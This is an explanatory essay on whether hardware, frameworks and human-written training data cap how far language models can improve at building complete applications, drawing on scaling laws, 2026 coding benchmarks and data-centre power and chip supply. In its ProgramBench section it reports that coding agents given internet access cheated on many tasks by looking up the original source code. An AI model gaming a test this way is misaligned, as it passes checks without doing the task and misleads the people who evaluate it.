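# Hardware and framework limits on how far future language models can improve at coding

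## The claim, and what would count as a limit

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Source code is text, so these models can also write software. Over a few years they have gone from finishing a programmer's line to producing whole programs from a written description. In MIT's *Can AI really code?*, an article on the obstacles to automated software engineering, the researcher Gu says that "code completion is the easy part; the hard part is everything else". A complete application, which must install, run and meet its whole specification, is much harder to write than a single function. A function has one purpose, and a programmer can often check it in seconds, but an application may have accounts, stored data, screens and an installer, and a fault in one of them can break the others.

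One view is that future models can become only so much better at building complete applications, the hard part of coding, because computing power is scarce, applications rest on existing software frameworks, and models learn from code that people wrote. Whether this is right depends on what kind of limit each of these is, and judging that requires knowing roughly how a coding model is made.

### Training and using a coding model

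A model reads and writes tokens, units of text about the size of a short word or part of one. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. Researchers measure the arithmetic this requires in FLOP, single operations on decimal numbers, or more loosely in GPU-hours, the time that specialised chips spend on it.

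Training starts with pretraining. The model predicts each token in an enormous body of text and code from the tokens before it, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers wherever the prediction was poor. The text stops at a date called the training cutoff, so a framework released a month later is absent. Pretraining makes the model good at continuing code much as people have continued it.

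Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then trains the model on its own attempts. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) describes one set-up. The model makes sixteen attempts at each problem, and an automatic checker marks each attempt +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is not. The checker looks at the final answer for mathematics and runs the program against tests for code. The training algorithm then subtracts the group's average from each mark. If four of the sixteen attempts succeed, the average is −0.5, so a correct attempt counts for +1.5 and a wrong one for −0.5. The algorithm makes the tokens of correct attempts more likely and those of wrong attempts less likely. If all sixteen succeed or all sixteen fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Someone has to supply the problem and a trustworthy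 check, but not a solution for the model to copy.

A trained model only outputs text. To build software, it needs a harness, a program that gives it tools and carries out its commands. The model writes a request to open a file or run the tests, the harness does so and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. A model that works in this loop is called a coding agent. The files it has opened, the error messages and its own earlier output must all fit in its context window, the number of tokens it can take into account at once. Carlini (2025) put the usual window at a few hundred thousand tokens in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, an essay published a week before he was due to join the AI company Anthropic. A Google DeepMind scientist quoted in Slashdot's *What Happens If AI Coding Keeps Improving?* expected windows of ten million tokens before long.

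### Frameworks and libraries

A library is reusable code that a developer's own program calls. For example, the developer of a small web application for booking courts at a tennis club may want it to send each member a PDF of the booking. She finds a PDF library, and her program calls it when she chooses.

A framework, such as Rails or Next.js, instead sets the application's structure and calls the developer's code. In Rails she writes a short method that stores a booking, and a line that links the method to a web address. When a member presses the button, Rails receives the request, finds the method and runs it. Replacing the PDF library later means changing a few lines, but replacing the framework can mean rebuilding most of the application, because nearly every file is placed and written according to Rails' conventions.

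### The argument and its missing premise

Set out in steps, the claim looks like this:

1. Computing power is scarce, and better models need more of it.
2. Applications depend on frameworks that already exist.
3. Models learn to program from code that people wrote.
4. Therefore, future models can become only so much better at building complete applications.

Each of the premises has some support. Carlini lists computing power and the money to pay for it among the things that could run out. On frameworks, a developer who works in MeTTa, a little-used language for AI research, complains in BusinessCloud that models help most with established ways of programming and so push programmers to stick to them. If he is right, the dependence may reinforce itself, since popular frameworks accumulate more code and new ones start further behind. A reader's comment under ploeh blog's *Does code quality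 still matter* (2026) illustrates the third premise with a programming language designed only for models. Training a model to use it would take a large amount of good, working code in that language, but people are unlikely to write such code by hand. IBM's *AI can write code, but can it beat software engineers?*, which also draws on Gu's research, reports that models do best on tasks that closely resemble their training examples and struggle more with rare languages and specialised libraries.

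But 4 does not follow from 1, 2 and 3. The premises list things that the building of applications depends on, and the conclusion is that improvement stops. An activity can depend on a scarce input and go on improving for a very long time. To reach 4 the argument needs a further premise, which its supporters seldom spell out:

- (L) Each of these constraints sets a ceiling, and not merely a rate limit or a cost limit.

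A ceiling is a level of ability that a model cannot exceed, however much of the scarce input it gets. A rate limit slows improvement without fixing where it ends. A cost limit leaves an ability possible but too expensive for most uses. A single ceiling, if low enough, would establish the conclusion. But the argument offers three reasons, and any constraint that turns out to limit only speed or price no longer supports 4.

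Carlini's essay has a good illustration of a ceiling. A taller tower brings its builder closer to the moon, and a hot-air balloon rises higher than any tower, but physics explains why no amount of bricks or hot air will get anyone there. He knows of no comparable law for language models. He says people have instead proposed lines they think models will not cross, and models had already crossed several of them, at least in part.

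Carlini's account of the American space programme illustrates a cost limit. NASA's share of government spending grew about fortyfold in the seven years after 1958, then fell by half within about five more and never recovered. The agency put twelve men on the moon between 1969 and 1972, and nobody had returned when he wrote five decades later, though the journey was still possible. Chip factories illustrate a rate limit. If manufacturers can add only so much capacity a year, a model that needs ten times today's computing power will still arrive, but later than its designers would like.

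Cost limits also change over time. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by letting them make use of longer outputs, so someone has to pay for the gain again at every use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast. Both can be true, since the newest capability may always be expensive even as last year's becomes cheap. A cost limit therefore has to be stated for a particular date, unlike a ceiling.

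A second gap is that a ceiling applies to a particular method. Khatri and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems and estimated that its pass rate would level off at 0.52 however long training went on. When they had the chips do the last step of the model's calculation with more precise numbers, the estimate rose to 0.61. If their fit is right, extra computing power alone would never have taken the first version that high. Carlini gives an older example from hardware, in which nobody could have packed a million vacuum tubes into a square inch, but then engineers invented the transistor. The conclusion in 4 is about future models in general, including those trained by methods not yet devised. So (L) has to hold for those methods too, and showing that one present method levels off does not establish that.

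### Why early results cannot show a ceiling

It would be convenient if the record of test scores settled the matter. Suppose that a model's score depends on computing power in this way:

score = A / (1 + K/C)

Here C is the computing power used in training, A is the ceiling, and K is the value of C at which the model reaches half of A. The formula is a simplified form of the one that Khatri and colleagues fit to their training runs, with the starting score set to zero and the steepness set to one. A rate limit slows the growth of C and a cost limit affects the price of C, but neither changes A.

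Now take two imaginary models, one with a ceiling of 0.8 and one with a ceiling of 1.

| Computing power C | A = 0.8, K = 4 | A = 1, K = 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Up to C = 4, the curves are never more than about two points apart. On a test of 100 tasks, chance shifts a score near 0.4 by about five points, so the test could not distinguish the two models. At C = 100, one model has nearly levelled off at 0.77 and the other has reached 0.95. The score of the model with the lower ceiling more than doubles over the first three rows, so fast progress is not evidence that there is no ceiling, or that there is a low one.

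Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the first part of an S-shaped curve can follow an exponential very closely. The term that eventually flattens the curve is present from the start, but it begins tiny and dominates only later.

Actual training runs behave like the table. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a mid-sized open model by reinforcement learning, once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics with some coding problems added. To the first 200 steps of each run they fitted a curve that levels off and another that rises for ever. Both fitted almost perfectly, accounting on average for more than 99% of the variation, and over that range they were often nearly indistinguishable. Then the researchers let both runs continue to step 350, which nearly doubled the computing power. The mathematics run stayed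 closer to the curve without a ceiling. The mixed run flattened. (The mathematics run must flatten at some point as well, since no score can pass 100%.)

A ceiling can sometimes be estimated in advance. Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run and predicted a final pass rate of 0.645. The run levelled off near 0.65. A power law, which is also a standard choice, predicted 1.0 from the same data. But the successful forecast covered one stable recipe that didn't change during the run, and it came late. The fitted midpoint, the counterpart of K, was no higher than about 11,300 GPU-hours in any of their larger runs, so a forecaster with 50,000 GPU-hours of results had already seen most of the bend.

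*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) could estimate ceilings only for its smallest models, which had 20 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), because only those runs had begun to level off. Larger models would have needed roughly ten times as much computing power per run. The small models' estimated ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47 and were higher where pretraining had gone better, another sign that the ceiling in one stage of training can depend on what happened in another.

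A flat score may also reflect the limits of the test more than those of the model. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) fits a curve to results on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and finds a limit near 95%. Any exam with a fixed list of questions produces such a limit, because a model that already answers nearly all of them correctly can't score much higher. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a related problem with the organisation's measure of the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. As METR ran short of tasks hard enough for newer models, the results came to depend more on the analysts' calculation methods, and correcting one modelling mistake lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. A score on complete applications can also stop at 1 because every program meets its whole specification.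 A ceiling at 1 would not support 4, which requires a ceiling well below that.

### Who expects a slowdown

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's measurements and placed its steepest point in June 2025, which would mean that the fastest growth was already over. They offered this as a plausible alternative to continued exponential growth and acknowledged that the data alone could not rule out either. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* cites their forecast as a warning, because the next model did not follow the flattening curve. Ord also expects a slowdown, but a later one. In *The Scaling Series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, from February 2026, he predicts "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026".

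Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, took the opposite view in a 2025 interview quoted by Slashdot. He expected computers to overtake people at writing code and stay ahead for good. His evidence came from programming contests, where the problems are short and have exact checks, so it bears only indirectly on complete applications. Carlini wrote in 2025 that he would not be surprised if, within about five years, models either plateaued or surpassed human experts at most economically useful thinking. By 2026, according to LWN's report of his talk, he still thought a plateau must come eventually but saw no particular reason to expect it at that point.

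## How well models build complete applications now

Programming contests are a poor guide to how well models build complete applications, but in 2026 several research groups tested this directly. Their results seem to conflict. In May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 correctly rebuilt one of the 200 programs in ProgramBench, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring). On E2E-SWE, a benchmark from October, the same model correctly built about 46% of 186 projects. The best models score above 80% on Vibe Code Bench, which covers web applications.

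### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents can rebuild 200 open-source programs without the source code. For each program, the agent gets only the executable (the file that a user runs) and the documentation, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. It can run the original as often as it likes but cannot read the executable's contents, and it may use any programming language. The agent has no internet access. When the researchers allowed access in a side experiment, a panel of judge models flagged cheating on 20–36% of tasks for three of the four models tested, usually because the agent had looked up the original source code.

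The programs range from 212 lines to 2.7 million, with a median of 8,635. They include the video converter FFmpeg, the database SQLite and the interpreter for the PHP language. An agent produced the hidden tests by running each original program on many inputs and recording the results, which the new program has to reproduce. The median task has 770 tests. The main score is the full resolution rate, the share of tasks on which a model's program passes every hidden test.

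At launch on 6 May 2026, that rate was zero for all nine models. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of tasks, and six models never reached 95% on any task. All nine did better on small command-line utilities than on programs like FFmpeg, and roughly the same programs were hard for all of them.

The time limit rarely stopped the agents, which submitted their programs voluntarily in 98.1% of runs. GPT-5.4 typically did so after only 17 commands. Among programs that passed at least three quarters of their tests, the median length was 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the originals. Some of the launch scores therefore come from agents that stopped early at their makers' default settings, and may not reliably show what the models could have done.

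No model had fully solved a task at launch, but less than a week later Lieret (2026) announced that GPT-5.5 had solved one. It did so at two reasoning settings, which control how much a model writes to itself before acting, using C at one and Python at the other. On the *ProgramBench* leaderboard of 11 May, the model at the higher setting fully resolved 0.5% of tasks (one program) and reached the 95% mark on 13.5% (27 programs). The best model at launch had reached that mark on six.

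### Building from a written specification

*E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent an empty folder and a written specification, typically about 17,000 characters long, but no program to imitate. The agent must produce a project that installs on a clean machine and passes every hidden test there. The specification must state every behaviour the tests check, except those that follow from common conventions, but the agent chooses the internal design. Each task is based on a real open-source project, and the median project is 7,360 lines long. The median task has 38 tests.

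The researchers ran thirteen models four times each. The full resolution rate went from 11.7% for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash to 67.7% for Claude Opus 5. Three versions of Claude Opus, all from 2026, give an idea of the speed of improvement:

| Model | Projects fully resolved |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% |

Opus 4.6 ran at a lower reasoning setting than the other two models, and more reasoning generally raises scores on this benchmark, so the first jump probably overstates the improvement somewhat. The two Gemini Flash models can be compared more fairly because both ran at the same setting. Version 3.6 resolved 11.7% of the projects and version 3.8 resolved 36.7%.

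The models could be reproducing the original projects' code from memory, since it is public. To check, Ding and colleagues split the generated code into overlapping runs of twelve code tokens and counted how many also occur in the original. For Opus 5, more than half of the runs matched on 25 of the 186 tasks. The number of such tasks was similar for Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, but was zero for eight of the thirteen models. One of those eight, GPT-5.6 Sol, still resolved 61.2% of the projects.

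The overlap also didn't help much. Opus 5's resolution rate was 9.6 percentage points higher on the 25 heavily overlapping tasks than on the rest, so excluding them would lower its overall score by only about 1.3 points. Fable 5 did slightly worse on the overlapping tasks. However, the method detects only near-verbatim copying, and would miss cases where a model remembered a project's design and wrote new code for it. Yang and colleagues addressed the same concern by making models use a different programming language, which lowered some models' scores and raised others'.

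### Building web applications

*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) contains descriptions of 100 web applications, half of them held back for the official test. Each description is less than a page long and written in non-technical language. One is for "Zeeter", a small social network where people post short messages, follow each other and search for users. The agent building the application can browse the web and use ready-made services for accounts, stored data, payments and email.

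A second AI agent then opens the finished application in a browser and follows prepared workflows, such as signing up or submitting a form, checking the outcome of each step. The 100 applications have 964 workflows in total, each with about ten steps. An application's score is the share of its workflows that pass, and a model's score is the average over applications. In March 2026 the best of 16 models scored 58.0%.

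Since 23 November, Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* has passed a workflow only if every step succeeds. Previously, 90% of the steps had to succeed. Vals AI re-graded the applications that the models had already built, and all the scores fell. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 83.5%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had 80.9% and Opus 5 had 70.4%.

The rise from 58.0% to 83.5% is hard to interpret exactly. The stricter rule makes the later score more impressive, but Vals AI also removed some impossible steps and added a second judge to throw out failures caused by the testing agent, and both changes raise scores.

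### Why the scores disagree

Program size explains little of the gap between the two benchmarks. The typical original in ProgramBench is only slightly longer than the typical original in E2E-SWE. ProgramBench has more very large programs, which lower its average score, but GPT-5.5 completed almost none of the small ones either.

Models score lower on larger tasks when the tasks are otherwise similar. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, is a benchmark of changes to existing code. Its reference solutions alter 67% more files and 89% more lines on average than those in the previous version. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped from 54.6% to 45.5% and Muse Wonder 1.0 from 47.0% to 24.3%, which widened the gap between them from about 8 points to 21. Cognition also tightened the marking criteria, so task size alone doesn't explain the lower scores.

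The precision of the specification probably explains more. In E2E-SWE the agent is told what the program must do, while in ProgramBench it has to find out by running the reference program with different options and observing, for example, how it reports a missing file. The documentation lists the options but not every detail of the output, so an agent that never tries a certain combination can't tell whether its own program handles it correctly. Ding and colleagues suggest that for some programs, discovering the behavior is harder than writing the code.

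Ding and colleagues also ran the same thirteen models on NL2Repo-Bench, an older collection of 104 Python projects where the agent again starts from a written specification. GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 61.2% of projects on E2E-SWE but 7.7% on NL2Repo-Bench, and Opus 5 resolved 67.7% and 22.1%. Scores were lower on NL2Repo-Bench even though its projects are smaller and the models wrote less text while working on them. One possible explanation, which Ding and colleagues offer, is that NL2Repo-Bench grades the results with each original project's own tests, which may check details that are not in the specification. They have an interest in this explanation because they made a competing benchmark, but it is hard to see what else would make smaller projects so much harder for every model.

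The descriptions in Vibe Code Bench are far shorter than either, but Vals AI intended them to be clear enough that independent developers could each build an application that passes every test. A short description can be precise enough if the tests check only ordinary expectations, since most people who have used a website know roughly what a sign-up page should do.

The benchmarks also differ in how they score partly working applications. An application that passes eight of its ten workflows scores 0.8 on Vibe Code Bench but would score zero under the rule that E2E-SWE and ProgramBench use. Opus 5's scores of 70.4% on Vibe Code Bench and 67.7% on E2E-SWE therefore measure different things, because the first is the average share of workflows that each application passed and the second is the share of applications that fully worked.

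*JoyFrontBench* (2026) scored the same work both by task and as whole applications. Five models built the front end, the part that runs in the user's browser, for 70 problems. Their average task score was 87.7%, but only 51.5% of the applications were acceptable as a whole. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest task score but came third on whole applications.

### The arithmetic of meeting every requirement

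A gap of this kind is what multiplication would lead one to expect. If a model meets each requirement with probability p, and the requirements are independent, the probability of meeting all n of them is

P(all met) = pⁿ

If p is 0.99 and an application has 38 requirements, the median number of tests in E2E-SWE, the model meets all of them with probability 0.99³⁸, or about 68%. The table also includes other values of p and has a second column for 770 requirements, the median number of tests in ProgramBench.

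| Chance of meeting one requirement | All of 38 | All of 770 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 14% | below 0.01% |
| 0.98 | 46% | below 0.01% |
| 0.99 | 68% | 0.04% |
| 0.999 | 96% | 46% |

A model that meets each requirement 99% of the time would do well on the shorter list but almost never complete the longer one. The formula can also be used to estimate p from a score. With 38 requirements, Opus 4.6's score of 22.6% corresponds to a p of about 0.962, and Opus 5's 67.7% to about 0.990. By this estimate, the failure rate fell from one requirement in 26 to about one in 98. A benchmark that gave partial credit would have shown this large improvement as a rise of less than three percentage points.

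Real requirements depend on one another, though. In the tennis club's booking application, a member has to log in before she can book a court, cancel a booking or receive a PDF. If the login page is broken, all of these fail. Vals AI describes a similar common fault. The part of the application that runs in the browser needs the address of the part that stores the data, and this address has to be set when the application is built. Some agents supply it only when the application starts, which is too late, and this error in one line of a configuration file can break most of the application's workflows. Weaker models got stuck on it for many turns or never solved it.

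This kind of dependence makes complete success more likely for the same average. Suppose again that the model meets 99% of 38 requirements on average. If no project had more than one failure, 38% of projects would have one and 62% would be complete. If all the failures fell in the same projects, so that each project met either every requirement or none, 99% would be complete. If failures were independent, 68% would be complete, which is much closer to the lower figure.

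Failures also cluster because some projects are harder than others. A model might meet nearly every requirement of a text-formatting tool and miss many in a database. The 770 tests of a ProgramBench task are also not 770 separate requirements, since many of them check the same features. The table therefore can't be used to forecast scores on either benchmark, but it does explain why scores that require perfection can be very low when models get most things right, and why those scores can then rise quickly.

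### Extending an application

All the benchmarks for building an application from scratch end when the agent submits its program, but most software keeps changing after its first release. For example, a tennis club may want a waiting list a year later, and the developer will have to add it to code written without one in mind.

Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* tests this with 36 problems, divided into 196 checkpoints. At the first checkpoint of each problem, the agent writes a small program. At each later one, it receives new requirements and has to extend its own code. One problem begins with a tool that creates database tables and adds or removes columns. Later the tool must also transform existing data, then undo changes, and finally work out the right order for changes that depend on each other. The agent doesn't see later requirements in advance, so its early design can make the later steps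 easy or very hard.

Snorkel AI reports three success rates. For GPT-5.6 Sol they are:

- 70.9% of checkpoints where the program passes the core tests,
- 32.1% where it passes all the tests for that checkpoint,
- 14.3% where it passes that checkpoint and every earlier one.

GPT-6 Astra had the best result on the last of these measures, 16.3% in November 2026. Scores drop sharply from the core tests to the full set because of special cases, which the agent has to anticipate using only the specification and a few examples.

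Progress here has been much slower than on E2E-SWE. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 9.7% of checkpoints (19) by the strictest measure, and Opus 5.5, which is newer than any Opus model in the E2E-SWE results, passed 14.3% (28) in its better run. Results for checkpoints within the same problem are somewhat correlated, so differences of a few places at the top of the leaderboard mean very little.

Snorkel AI measures how much of a program's complexity sits in a few overcomplicated functions, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4 has the tidiest result on the leaderboard, at 0.28, but passes fewer checkpoints than GPT-5.6 Sol, whose code measures 0.66. This is evidence against messy structure being the main thing holding the scores down. The models differ in many other ways, though, so structure may still matter.

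*Multi-step SWE* (2026) uses a similar design to test newer models. Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of individual steps but only 18.5% of whole tasks. On 38 of the 69 tasks, all nine models failed every attempt. Models did worst on tasks in which the agent builds a system and then changes its behaviour from one release to the next. Across all models, 2.9% of attempts at these tasks succeeded, compared with 15.0% for tasks about making a program faster.

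Opus 5.5 succeeded at least once in four attempts on 31.9% of tasks. If it had the same 18.5% chance of success on every task, four independent attempts would produce at least one success on 56% of them. Its failures are therefore concentrated in particular tasks, and a second try would not correct most of them.

Both benchmarks have agents extend their own code. Researchers at Alibaba and several Asian universities instead used requests from real coding sessions, according to Arab 48's *رغم تقدمها* (2026), an Arabic-language news report. They started with 37,463 requests to change existing software and looked for signs of trouble, such as a user rephrasing the request several times or undoing the agent's edits by hand. Experts chose 273 tasks from these and wrote 2,331 hidden acceptance criteria. GPT-6 Astra, which came first among ten models, met 69.9% of the criteria on average but completed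 only 26.4% of the tasks. Opus 5 completed 18.3%.

These tasks were chosen to be hard, so the 26.4% figure doesn't estimate how often Astra satisfies an ordinary request. Astra completed 41% of the local changes, where the instructions could include images or recordings, but only 17.9% of the changes across a whole codebase. All ten models did worse on tasks that combined three or four kinds of change than on tasks that involved one or two.

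The figures also give a rough check on independence. There are about 8.5 criteria per task. If Astra met each one independently with probability 0.699, it would complete around 5% of tasks. The real figure is five times as high, which suggests that the failures bunch together in some tasks and leave others untouched. (The number of criteria varies between tasks, which accounts for some of the difference.)

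Models seem to have trouble with unfamiliar code written by other people even without this selection for frustrated users. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) has 100 change requests that practising engineers wrote for large open-source projects. Seven models each tried every request five times. On 80 of the requests, no model earned full credit in all five runs. But the benchmark also includes only tasks that were difficult for current models, so the count is better evidence of how reliably models handle hard requests than of how common such requests are.

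### What these scores can tell us about a ceiling

Models are still improving on the harder benchmarks, so their low scores there don't show that they have reached their limit. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the score rose from 51.9% to 67.7% on E2E-SWE, from 13.5% to 22.1% on NL2Repo-Bench and from 10.3% to 18.3% on the Alibaba-led test. However, as with the two imaginary models earlier, rising scores don't rule out a ceiling further up.

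Tasks that no model has solved can't yet support a ceiling on what models can do, because the list of them depends on which models someone has tried, and at what settings. *Multi-step SWE* has 38 unsolved tasks, and if there is something that models cannot do, it should be among them. But on 6 May no model had solved any of the 200 ProgramBench tasks, and by 12 May a model had solved one, though it may have been among the easiest. To support a ceiling, a list of unsolved tasks would have to stay the same through several generations of models, and these benchmarks are too new for that.

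The leading scores on Vibe Code Bench have begun to cluster, with less than five points between second place and tenth. This could reflect a ceiling somewhat above 80%, a few unusually difficult workflows in the benchmark's fixed set, or occasional grader mistakes. One way to distinguish these explanations is to check which workflows the leading models fail. If they all fail the same ones, and the workflows are sound, the failures may reflect a real limit. If each model fails different ones, then at least one model can complete each workflow, and the remaining problem is reliability.

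SlopCodeBench is the strongest evidence for a low limit on models' coding ability, since its scores are low and have risen slowly. But its strictest measure would rise slowly even if models were improving steadily, because one early mistake causes every later checkpoint in the problem to fail.

A more precise version of the claim is that models may always get some small share of requirements wrong, however much anyone trains them. If failures were independent, a permanent error rate of 1% per requirement would cap the full resolution rate at 68% for projects with 38 requirements and at nearly zero for projects with 770. The cap would fall as applications grew. If failures clustered, the cap would be higher but would still exist.

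It therefore matters whether the error rate has a floor, but the three Opus scores are too few to settle that. An agent's final error rate also depends on how many of its own mistakes it can find, because it can run its program, notice that the login page is broken and repair it before handing the work in.

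## Computing power for training

Developers can usually lower a model's error rate by training it with more computing power. How far the error rate can fall depends on how much each increase in computing power lowers it, and on how much more computing power the industry can build and pay for.

### Counting training compute

The amount of arithmetic in pretraining depends almost entirely on the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. The blogger Dynomight, in *First principles on AI scaling*, gives the usual rule for the total in FLOP:

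C ≈ 6ND

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. For each parameter, the chips do roughly one multiplication and one addition to predict the token, then about four more operations to work out how to adjust the parameter.

For example, Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. The rule gives 3.6×10²⁵ FLOP. Analysts can also estimate the total from the hardware. The run used 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 72 days, according to a 2024 analysis by Epoch AI. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and if the chips averaged 40% of that speed, the total is 4.0×10²⁵ FLOP, fairly close to the first estimate. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often express computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same capacity.

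### What a scaling law predicts

Researchers fit a scaling law to many training runs to predict a model's error from the size of the run. They measure the error as loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that came next in the text. A model that always gave that token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022:

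loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The term with N shrinks as the model grows and the term with D shrinks as the training text grows, but E stays the same. E was about 1.69 for the text in that study, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of roughly 18%. No model can do much better because people can continue most sentences in many ways.

The loss above E is the part that more training can remove. Dynomight estimated, when GPT-4 was new, that halving this part from 0.24 to 0.12 would raise the price of a training run from $2.5 million to about $230 million, assuming unlimited data. That is 92 times as much computing power for half the error, so the removable error falls roughly as C^−0.15:

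| Computing power | Removable error left |
|---|---|
| 1× | 100% |
| 10× | 70% |
| 100× | 49% |
| 1,000× | 35% |
| 10,000× | 24% |

The first tenfold increase in computing power removes 30% of the original error, while the fourth removes about 10% and takes a thousand times as much extra computing power. Under this formula, returns diminish steeply but never reach zero. The formula may not hold at scales far beyond the training runs that researchers fitted it to.

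More computing power can improve a model only up to a limit if the training data stay fixed, because the part of the loss that depends on the amount of data, D, then stops shrinking. Dynomight calculates that no amount of computing power could have made a model trained on GPT-3's text as good at prediction as Google's PaLM, which had more text. Whether developers will run out of code to train on is a separate question from the supply of chips.

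### From lower loss to working applications

E concerns predicting what a person wrote, so it isn't the floor on coding errors that the last section left open. There are many ways to write a working program. The developer of the tennis club's application might call a variable "booking" or "reservation". A model that can't tell which she chose has a higher loss, but the program works with either name.

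Conversely, a one-line configuration error like the one Vals AI described adds almost nothing to a loss averaged over tens of thousands of tokens, even if it breaks much of the application. A model can therefore get much better at programming while its loss hardly changes, or the reverse. Loss also measures how well a model continues text that people have already written, whereas a coding agent has to continue its own text, including its mistakes.

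Dynomight tried to relate loss to performance on BigBench, a large collection of language tasks. Scores seemed to rise sharply once the removable error fell below about 0.5, but the trend was based on three models, and Dynomight warned readers not to trust it. Low loss also isn't worth much if the model has only become good at predicting poor text.

The scaling law gives a reason to expect that larger training runs will keep producing better models, but it can't be used to predict how many more applications will install and run.

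### Electric power

In 2024 Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. That would lead to a run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP, some 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's. Epoch AI concluded that this would probably be feasible, and estimated the largest run that each physical constraint would allow:

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3×10²⁹ |
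| Power across several sites | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacture | 10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ |
| Communication delay | 3×10³⁰ to 10³² |

Power looked likely to run short first. Llama's training run needed 27 megawatts for chips, cooling and other equipment, and a run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. However, Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, calculating with less precise numbers to double efficiency again, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or 6 gigawatts. A later report by Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, forecasts that a leading run will need more than 4 gigawatts by 2030, according to Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*.

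Six gigawatts is little more than 1% of the power that the United States generated on average in 2023, but getting it to one place in time is difficult. A new transmission line typically takes about ten years, a new power station waits around five years for a grid connection, and a transformer can take two years to arrive. Developers can avoid some of these delays by building gas plants or solar farms, which take under two years. Epoch AI estimated that power infrastructure would cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030, so cost alone would not rule out a supply of this size.

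So far, construction has kept pace. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the largest sites are close to a gigawatt and take about two years to build. If the doubling continued, the record would rise from one gigawatt to four in 20 months, by the middle of 2028.

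Computing capacity grows faster than power because newer chips do more with each watt. Epoch AI found in June that the record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest known site, now has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Running all of it for three and a half months at 40% of full speed would perform about 5×10²⁷ FLOP. That is ten times the compute of xAI's Grok 4 training run, the largest known to Epoch AI in mid-2026.

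To reach 2×10²⁹ FLOP in the same time, a site would need 37 times the capacity of Colossus 2. If capacity doubles every seven months, the first such site would exist in late 2029. Announced plans imply slower growth. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, which implies a doubling time of nearly eleven months. At that pace, no site would be large enough until 2031. Longer training runs, or training across several sites, would bring the date forward.

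### Chips and memory

An AI chip combines processors with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep them running. In 2024, the memory and the packaging that joins the parts were in short supply. TSMC, Nvidia's main chip manufacturer, was about to more than double its packaging capacity within a year, from at most 15,000 wafers a month to at least 33,000. (A wafer is a silicon disc that a factory cuts into chips.) Memory was nearly sold out until 2026. Making the processors themselves was less of a problem, since Nvidia's H100s needed only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for that type of chip.

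Epoch AI calculated that a training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would take almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one developer could obtain a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to total about 100 million. Customers had received roughly 15 million by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The total capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the installed total grew at the same rate, it would pass 100 million around the beginning of 2028.

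All these chips need packaging and memory, so neither shortage has stopped the expansion, although it has slowed. Sales grew about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between chip generations.

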